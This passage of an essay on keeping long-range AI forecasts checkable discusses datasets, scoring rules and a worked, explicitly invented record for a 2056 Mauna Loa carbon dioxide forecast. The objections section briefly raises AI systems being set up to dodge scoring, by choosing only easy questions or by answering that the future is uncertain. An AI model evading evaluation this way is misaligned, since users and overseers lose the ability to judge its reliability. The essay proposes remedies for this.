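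Choosing the questions is a harder problem, because today's researchers know the answers. Suppose they choose 20 famous surprises, such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. A forecaster who gave each one a sensible 5% chance would get a Brier score of 0.90, while one who gave every event 100% would get a perfect 0. The wording of a question can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a question about an election can reveal who won the primaries.

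Researchers could reduce this bias by taking questions mechanically from documents of the time. For every table in a statistical yearbook for 1930, they could ask whether the figure would at least double by 1960, and for each member of the League of Nations, whether it would still be independent. Before a model answered any questions, researchers could count how many of the 1960 figures exist, which would show which kinds of claim stay checkable. They would have to annul a question about the League's own budget in 1960, because the League dissolved in 1946.

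A related difficulty is that libraries keep and scan what later generations care about, which *Vintage Large Language Models* calls a "shadow of the future". A pamphlet on rockets from the 1920s was probably more likely to survive than one on an invention that came to nothing, so the archive may contain clues about what mattered later. The archive also represents some people much better than others. For example, nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library.

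If talkie forecast 1960 badly, the reason might be that it is a weak model. On the test with everyday scenes, it scored about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) kept its main task for talkie short partly because the model has trouble staying coherent in long conversations. Researchers could check whether the length of the forecast also matters by asking similar questions about 1932, 1940 and 1960. Good forecasts for 1932 and poor ones for 1960 would suggest that the problem was the length of the forecast. But all the questions would come from a period with one depression and one world war, so even thousands of them would amount to far fewer independent tests. Models with other cutoffs would add some variety. The family that Göttlich and colleagues are building has cutoffs from 1913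 to 1946, so researchers could compare forecasts of 1960 made from different distances.

Later cutoffs allow stronger models. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to four billion parameters, trained on dated web text, come close to similar models without a cutoff in common-sense reasoning. One of the small models that Arunkumar and colleagues used was trained on text ending in December 1999. Researchers could give it any of Tetlock's 1997 questions that were still open then, such as whether North Korea would declare itself a nuclear power by 2022, and compare its probabilities with those his forecasters gave.

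## What the cases share, and a worked record for an AI forecast to 2056

A model trained on old text can easily produce forecasts, but whether anyone can check them depends on the same few things as in the other cases. The table lists which of these each case had.

| Case | Precise wording | Probability stored | Provable date | Full set kept | Judge named | Check carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
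| Old technology forecasts | Sometimes | Almost never | Yes, in print | Partly | No | For some, decades later |
| 25-year political forecasts | Mostly | Yes, in steps of 0.1 | To the year | Yes | No, the researchers decided | Yes |
| Bets and public questions | Varies | On Metaculus, not in bets | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes, with some disputes |
| Tournament to 2100 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the early questions | 38 of 172 questions by mid-2025 |
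| Study registration | Often not | No | Yes | Yes, once registered | No | Seldom |
| Company pledges | Varies | No | Often only on the company's site | No | No | Seldom |
| Digital timestamps | Not covered | Not covered | Yes | Only with a public log | Not covered | Anyone can check the date |
| AI-written questions | Mostly | Yes | On the company's word | Yes | AI agents | Yes, within months |
| Models trained on old text | Seldom a forecast at all | Only implied | Weakened by leakage | Not yet | No | Not for decades ahead |

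No case had all six. People mostly recorded what they needed at the time. Tetlock wanted to score probabilities, so he kept them carefully but dated them only by year. Trial registries exist to expose late changes, so they date entries very well but record no probabilities. The last column depends mainly on whether checking was somebody's job. One foundation paid to have the old technology forecasts graded, another had promised to settle the bets, and FutureSearch needed the outcomes for its own research. Checking seldom happened when it was left to interested readers.

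Some of these gaps can be repaired later. Someone in 2056 can appoint a judge for a forecast that never named one, and a judge can sometimes work out what vague wording meant. But nobody can recover a probability that the forecaster didn't write down, prove a date without evidence from the time, or find the forecasts that a company deleted. A forecaster with only an hour should therefore record the probability, the date and the full set of forecasts first.

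### The present state of the Mauna Loa record

Suppose that in December 2026 an AI system forecasts the average concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, for the year 2056. It gives a 90% probability that the average will be between 460 and 540 parts per million (ppm). Few quantities make a forecast easier to check. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California began measuring the concentration there in March 1958, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has taken its own measurements in parallel since May 1974, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2*. The average for July 2026 was 429.12 ppm.

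The eruption of Mauna Loa in November 2022 put even this record at risk. Lava buried about 6,000 feet of the observatory's road and destroyed its power lines. Ten days later, staff from NOAA and the University of Hawaii installed replacement instruments on Mauna Kea, a dormant volcano nearby, according to a NOAA release carried by Big Island Video News' *Mauna Loa Observatory road restored 3 years after lava flow* (2026). Measurements on Mauna Loa resumed in July 2023 with solar panels and batteries. By May 2026, 62 of the observatory's 91 daily measurement programmes were running. A temporary road has been complete since 26 March 2026, but NOAA's *Mauna Loa Baseline Observatory* gives no date for restoring mains power.

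Losing funding is now a bigger worry for Mauna Loa than lava. The US administration's 2027 budget request would abolish NOAA's research office and end funding for its climate laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026). Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that Mauna Loa is among the sites that would lose funding, and that a pause in federal grants had already led to staff furloughs in April at the laboratory that runs it.

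Congress refused to abolish the office for 2026 and looks likely to refuse again. A House committee's report and a Senate draft from November would both keep the office and its laboratories, according to *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026). Neither is law yet, and *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) gives the funding deadline as 11 December 2026. So the measurements continue, but anyone relying on them for 2056 depends on Congress funding them in about thirty more budgets.

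### The complete record

A full record of the forecast might read as follows. The AI system, its developer and the log are invented, and the real organisations it names have not agreed to take part. A real record should include the judge's written acceptance.

- **Forecast.** The annual mean concentration of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa Observatory for the calendar year 2056 will be at least 460.00 ppm and at most 540.00 ppm. Probability: 90%, with 5% below the range and 5% above it.
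- **Units.** Micromoles of carbon dioxide per mole of dry air, abbreviated as ppm, to two decimal places.
- **Primary source.** The 2056 figure in NOAA's file of Mauna Loa annual means, or in its successor, as it stands on 1 December 2057. Later revisions do not count. Attachment A is a copy of the current file and its notes.
- **Fallback sources, in this order.** (1) The Scripps annual mean for Mauna Loa. (2) The annual mean from any site above 3,000 metres on the island of Hawaii that NOAA or Scripps uses in place of Mauna Loa. (3) The global annual mean from NOAA or, failing that, from the World Meteorological Organization, plus the average difference between Mauna Loa and that global mean over the last ten years for which both exist.
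- **Closed observatory or missing months.** If NOAA fills a gap with measurements from another site and publishes an annual mean for Mauna Loa, that figure counts. If a source has no annual mean but at least nine monthly means, the judge takes the missing months from the next source that has them, corrects for the usual difference between the two sources in those months, and averages all twelve. If a source has fewer than nine, the judge moves to the next source.
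- **Changed calibration scale.** The forecast uses the scale known as X2019. If NOAA has adopted another scale and published a conversion, the judge converts the figure back to X2019. Otherwise the judge uses the figure as published.
- **Judge.** The chief scientist of the Met Office, the UK's weather service, or somebody they appoint. If nobody holds that post or its holder declines, the duty passes to the president of the American Geophysical Union, and then to the head of the library that holds this record. Nobody with a financial interest in the developer may judge. The judge publishes a verdict, with reasons, by 30 June 2058.
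- **Annulment.** The judge annuls the forecast only if no listed source supplies a figure by that date. Wars, new climate policies and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air are not grounds for annulment.
- **Baseline forecast.** 501 ppm, with a range of 480 to 523 ppm, from extending the trend of 2013–2023 in a straight line.
- **Scoring rule.** The interval score for a 90% range, applied to both the forecast and the baseline.
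- **Model.** Forecaster 7, fixed version 2026-11-20, with training text ending in March 2026, reasoning effort "high" and temperature 1. The developer ran one prompt 20 times and took the median of the 20 lower limits and the median of the 20 upper limits. It made no other runs. Attachment B holds the prompt, all 20 answers and every page the model read.
- **Full set.** This is entry 212 of 400 in the developer's public log of forecasts to 2056. The developer may not remove any entry.
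- **Timestamp and copies.** The developer enters two hashes of the whole file, SHA-256 and SHA-3, in a public ledger on the day of the forecast. Libraries in three countries hold the full text and attachments.
- **Reviews.** Every five years from 2031 to 2051, the library compares the latest annual mean with the baseline, which passes 441 ppm in 2031 and 465 ppm in 2041. It also confirms that the sources and the judge still exist, opens the files and renews the timestamp. The developer may add a new forecast at a review but may not change this one.

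### Where the rules come from

The record names a particular file because NOAA's datasets handle the outage from the eruption differently. NOAA (2024) publishes a file of annual means that gives 421.08 ppm for 2023 and covers the outage with measurements from Mauna Kea, about 21 miles away. A more detailed NOAA dataset, described in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Dry Air Mole Fractions from quasi-continuous measurements* (Thoning, Crotwell and Mund, 2024), has no Mauna Loa data for January to June 2023.

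A judge who averaged the remaining months would probably get too low a figure, because carbon dioxide peaks in May and then falls while northern plants grow. If a forecast for 2023 had specified only "the annual mean at Mauna Loa", one side could have defended 421.08 and the other could have asked to annul the forecast because half the year's air was sampled on a different mountain.

The calibration rule deals with a smaller problem. Laboratories measure carbon dioxide by comparing air with cylinders of reference gas, and they sometimes find that they assigned slightly wrong values to the cylinders. Thoning and colleagues report that moving from the previous scale to X2019 typically changed results by 0.1 to 0.2 ppm, and by up to about 0.3 ppm in some years. NOAA also revises recent figures for other reasons, so the record specifies the day the judge reads the file. These changes would matter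 only if the outcome fell very close to 460 or 540 ppm.

Choosing the fallback sources is harder because many of them could fail together. Scripps uses separate instruments and sampling methods (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm*), but it measures at the same observatory, so another lava flow could stop both records. NOAA's global average combines measurements from many sites (Lan, Tans and Thoning, 2025, *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*). It would continue if Mauna Loa were lost, but not if the laboratory that calculates it closed.

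That is why the list ends with an international body, although its average also uses American measurements. In Terra Daily's *Scientists warn of record heat, threats to climate monitoring*, the climate scientist Peter Thorne says that for the first time in his lifetime the world's observing systems are "systematically either actively degrading or at risk".

The baseline comes from a rule that anyone can recalculate. In NOAA's file, the annual mean rose from 396.74 ppm in 2013 to 421.08 in 2023, or 2.434 ppm a year. Another 33 years at that rate gives

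421.08 + 33 × 2.434 = 501.4 ppm

The line has held up so far. The Met Office expects a rise of 3.51 ppm to 432.2 ppm in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güçlü El Nino nedeniyle karbon emisyonları 2027'de "olağan dışı" ölçüde artabilir*. That implies about 428.7 ppm for 2026, and the line gives 428.4. The Met Office's *Climate News* (2026) attributes the unusually large forecast rise to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that reduces how much carbon dioxide plants, soils and oceans absorb. One such year can shift an annual mean by a ppm or so, so a single year above the line is weak evidence against it.

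The same file can be used to test the rule on the past, by extending the previous ten years' trend for another thirty years from each starting year between 1969 and 1993. All 25 of these forecasts would have been too low, by between 8 and 22 ppm, because the rise kept accelerating. The baseline's range of 480 to 523 ppm is its central forecast plus or minus the largest of these errors. The range is crude because the 25 tests overlap heavily and future cuts in emissions could make the forecast too high instead. It is still a benchmark that the AI system's forecast should improve on.

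### Scoring a range

The Brier score works for yes-or-no questions. For a range, forecasters can use the interval score, which adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range. If the range runs from l to u and should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, then

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

Lower is better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each ppm outside costs 20 points. If the 2056 figure is 500 ppm, it falls inside the AI system's range and the score is just the width:

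540 − 460 = 80

If the figure is 550 ppm, it falls 10 ppm outside:

80 + 20 × 10 = 280

The factor of 20 means that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the range they actually believe. Raising the upper limit by 1 ppm adds one point for certain and saves 20 points if the outcome is above the new limit. This improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks the chance of such an outcome is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side, as specified in the record.

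The score also shows what the AI system gains and loses by giving a wider range than the baseline:

| Outcome in 2056 | AI forecast (460–540) | Baseline (480–523) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 80 | 43 |
| 550 ppm | 280 | 583 |

The AI system beats the baseline only if the outcome is below about 478 ppm or above about 525 ppm. To reach 540 ppm, the concentration would have to rise by an average of 3.7 ppm a year from 2026, faster than the Met Office expects even for the El Niño year of 2027. To reach only 460 ppm, it would have to rise by about 1 ppm a year, roughly the rate of 1963 to 1973. The forecast is meant to record judgements such as whether to give each of these possibilities a 5% chance.

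Disputes over calibration look less serious under this score. Moving an outcome from 540.0 to 540.3 ppm changes the verdict from "inside" to "outside" but raises the score only from 80 to 86.

A single score can't show whether the system is well calibrated, since one in ten good 90% ranges should miss. To judge calibration, the judge needs the other 399 forecasts in the log. But interval scores are in the units of the question, so averaging this one with the score for a forecast in dollars would be meaningless. The developer can solve this by dividing each score by a number fixed in advance, such as the width of the baseline's range. Dividing by the baseline's eventual score could reward a forecaster for giving a range they didn't believe, because that score depends on the outcome.

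### Turning a claim about the present into forecasts

Suppose an AI system claims in 2026 that a new plastic for artificial hips is safe. As worded, the claim is too vague to check. The record should identify the plastic by its composition, since a manufacturer may change the recipe and keep the name, and an archive should store samples. The record should also define "safe", for example as causing serious harm to no more than one patient in 100 over 20 years. The system gives the claim a 90% probability under this definition.

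Nobody can observe that directly, because doctors can't always tell what caused a patient's pain or infection. The system therefore also forecasts things that people will be able to observe. All the figures here are invented.

| Observable consequence | Due at the end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5% of the first 5,000 patients in a named national register have needed a repeat operation on the hip | 2037 | 90% |
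| Their rate of repeat operations is at most 1.2 times that of patients who received the standard plastic in the same years | 2047 | 80% |
| Of 200 tissue samples taken during repeat operations, fewer than ten show a specified reaction to the plastic | 2047 | 75% |
| No regulator in the United States, the European Union or Japan has withdrawn the plastic because of harm to patients | 2047 | 93% |

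The comparison with the standard plastic probably matters most, because surgeons may get better or worse at fitting any artificial hip. The regulators' silence is the weakest evidence, for the same reason that Rees and Pinker could learn little about Covid from the health agencies' silence. The record also needs a rule for patients who die or move abroad, because they might otherwise drop out of the figures.

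A reader in 2037 will want to know how much the result should affect the original claim. As with a warning sign of catastrophe, the system can answer that in advance, here by giving two more numbers. Suppose it expects the 5% limit to hold with a probability of 95% if the plastic is safe and 40% if it isn't. The overall forecast is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895

or about 90%, as in the table. If the limit holds, the probability that the plastic is safe rises from 90% to 0.855/0.895, or 96%. If the limit fails, the probability falls to 0.045/0.105, or 43%. The test would therefore do little to confirm the claim, but it could do a lot of damage to it.

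### Objections

Precise criteria may miss what matters. Most people care more about heat, harvests and floods than about the carbon dioxide over one volcano, and a forecaster could be right about 500 ppm and badly wrong about all three. Asking several narrow questions, as with the slogan about medicine, works fairly well for the implant because people already know many of the ways implants fail. It works poorly when the important development is one nobody has thought of in 2026. A judge could also write a short opinion on whether the larger claim came true. That would help readers, but judges might disagree, so the opinion should stay separate from the score.

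Scoring may also lead AI systems to make only safe claims. A developer could have its system forecast only that the sun will rise, or give carbon dioxide a range of 300 to 700 ppm. The scoring rule penalizes the wide range, which would receive 400 penalty points even if it contained the outcome. The rule can't stop the developer from choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose them, and any question the system declines should receive the baseline's score. A system would then gain nothing by declining questions where it could beat the baseline.

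These replies are good for an organised test but weak for ordinary conversation, where most people will encounter AI forecasts. A developer worried about its reputation can train a chatbot to answer that the future is uncertain, and no scoring rule applies to an answer without a number. Some caution would still be an improvement. If a system can't forecast carbon dioxide better than a straight line, its users should know that the line does at least as well.

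Full records cost money, although less than the length of the example suggests. All 400 forecasts in the log could share the same judge, libraries, timestamp and model details. Suppose the judge charges $1,000 per forecast in today's money, payable in 2057, and a fund earns 2% a year above inflation for 31 years. The developer would have to set aside

$1,000 / 1.02³¹ = $541

for each forecast, or about $216,000 for all of them. It could cut this to $54,000 by paying for only 100 checks, with the judge drawing the 100 by lot in 2057. If the questions were independent, and the system's 90% ranges were well calibrated, about 90 of the 100 should contain the outcome, with a standard error of three. That is enough to expose a system whose ranges contain the outcome only 75% of the time. And because nobody would know in 2026 which forecasts the judge would draw, the developer would have to write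 all 400 properly.

Privacy is harder to protect. The implant record depends on medical histories, and a prompt may contain a customer's confidential documents. The best protection is to store as little as possible. The hospital register can keep the patients' details and give the judge only totals, and a developer can seal private passages and publish the rest. Removing names is weak protection, because someone in 2056 may be able to identify patients by combining the record with other data. Encryption is also weak over thirty years, because the method may be broken in that time. Some forecasts will therefore be harder to check, but for medical records that is often the right choice.

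The most serious objection is that nobody may be paid to check in 2056. Curiosity has seldom been enough, so relying on it is the weakest reply. A better reply is that AI systems will probably do the work for almost nothing. That seems likely for carbon dioxide, where the judge only has to read one number from a file. But somebody must still choose the system, deal with the cases it gets wrong and publish the result, and the developer's successors may prefer that nobody does.

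Money set aside at the start is the strongest protection. An independent library could hold the fund and pay whoever delivers a reasoned verdict by the deadline. Any unclaimed money would go to the next judge on the list. This still depends on the library surviving and honoring the arrangement.

A fund also does little to influence the developer in 2026, because the people who approve a careless forecast will have retired by the time it is judged. The five-yearly reviews help a little, because if the concentration in 2036 is already far outside the path implied by the system's range, the developer's customers can find out while some of those people are still working.
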